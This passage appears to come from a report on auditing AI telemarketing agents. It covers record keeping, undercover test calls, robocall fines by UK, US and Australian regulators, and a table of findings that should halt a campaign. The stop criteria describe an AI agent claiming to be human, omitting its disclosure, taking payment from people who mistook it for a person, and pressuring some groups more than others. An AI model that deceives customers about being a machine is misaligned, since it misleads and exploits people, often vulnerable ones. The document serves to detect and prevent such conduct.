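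A customer may also learn during the interview that the kind caller was a machine. The interviewer should say so plainly, without making the customer feel foolish, and offer to review or cancel anything the customer agreed to.

### Records and inspectors

An outsider can repeat the audit only if Calder keeps separate audio and timings for each speaker, every trigger and the agent's response, the agent's classification of who or what answered, and any agreement or complaint. Calder also needs to record which version of the model, script and instructions handled each call. Without the version records, nobody can tell whether a fault belongs to the current agent or to one the supplier replaced in March. In the United States, FTC rules now require telemarketers to keep most records for five years. Where no such rule applies, Calder should delete recordings once the audit and any disputes are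 over.

EU market surveillance authorities can demand documents and obtain products under a cover identity. An outside auditor has only the access that Calder's contract allows, so the contract should let the auditor choose which calls to review. If Calder chooses them, the auditor can learn little about the other calls.

An undercover tester can't ring an outbound agent and has to wait for it to call. A regulator or consumer group can get test numbers onto calling lists by signing up as a customer or filling in the web forms that feed those lists. Volunteers of different ages then answer the calls and follow a script. This shows how the agent behaves when the company doesn't know anyone is checking.

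### Enforcement so far

The closest British cases involve recorded human voices. In September 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined two energy companies a total of £550,000. According to the ICO's *Warning over robo calls as energy firms fined half a million pounds* (2025), people heard "Jo", "Helen" or "Ian" and thought they were talking to someone in the UK, but call agents abroad were playing clips recorded by voice actors. The companies were fined for making automated marketing calls without consent, not for hiding what the voices were.

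The ICO's *Green Spark Energy Ltd* (2025) describes how the regulator built its case from complaint trends and later searched for evidence under a warrant. The company made almost 9.6 million calls and drew 497 complaints, or about one for every 19,000 calls. One complaint came from a 91-year-old man with cancer, whose wife had advanced Alzheimer's. A lack of complaints is very weak evidence that a company's customers understood.

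The ICO also published signs of such calls, including pauses before replies and irrelevant answers to unusual questions. Current AI agents may show neither sign, so the public will probably report fewer of these calls. In July 2026 the ICO fined two home improvement companies £370,000 over nuisance calls that targeted vulnerable people. One of the companies often used the same kind of software, according to ICO (2026).

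American regulators have also relied on other rules. After the fake Biden calls, the telecom company Lingo agreed to pay $1 million for its part in transmitting them, and the FCC proposed a $6 million fine for the consultant behind them, Feiner reported. In July 2026 the calling platform Voximplant settled an FCC investigation into whether it had followed the rules on preventing illegal robocalls, according to the National Law Review. None of these British or American penalties was for failing to disclose an AI.

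Private lawsuits are adding to the pressure. *Honda Dealer Sued For 'Obnoxious' AI Robocalls* (Kalmowitz, 2026) covers a suit by a man who didn't want to sell his car, and Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* covers a proposed class action in Texas against law firms looking for clients. *AI bots now cold-calling Australians about their super, ASIC warns* (Recamara, 2026) reports that ASIC, Australia's financial regulator, has released recordings of AI bots cold-calling people about their pensions. The recordings let people hear what such a call sounds like before they get one.

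### When to stop calling

Before seeing any results, Calder should decide what would halt the campaign, because a manager with a sales target can always find a reason to wait for more data.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent tells a customer who asked that it is human | Pause all calls until the supplier has found the cause |
| The opening disclosure is missing on calls with a common feature, such as one telephone network | Stop every call with that feature |
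| The agent takes payment from someone who had plainly mistaken it for a person | Stop taking agreements by AI, and have staff contact the customer |
| Understanding in any group falls below the minimum Calder has set | Stop AI calls to that group and use staff |
| Matched pairs show less protection or more pressure for one kind of voice | Stop all sales calls until a new test shows no gap |
| Needless repeats rise and nothing else changes | Keep calling and adjust the triggers |

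A single false claim is enough reason to pause the calls because the same model handles all of them, and whatever caused the false claim could soon cause another. If the supplier can't reproduce or explain it, Calder should resume with a small number of calls and have people listen to all of them.

The auditor needn't wait for 200 interviews to act on poor understanding. Suppose Calder requires at least 80% of customers in every group to know that they spoke to an AI. If 16 or more of the first 50 older customers don't know this, the campaign should stop for that group. A result at least that bad would occur only about 3% of the time if the true rate were 80%.

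Stopping the agent does more harm on a wellbeing service, where some people rely on the calls. A city that stops its agent should have staff ring those people instead, starting with anyone who lives alone. Calder can wait, but it should have a person contact the customers who renewed while the fault was present and offer to cancel without charge.
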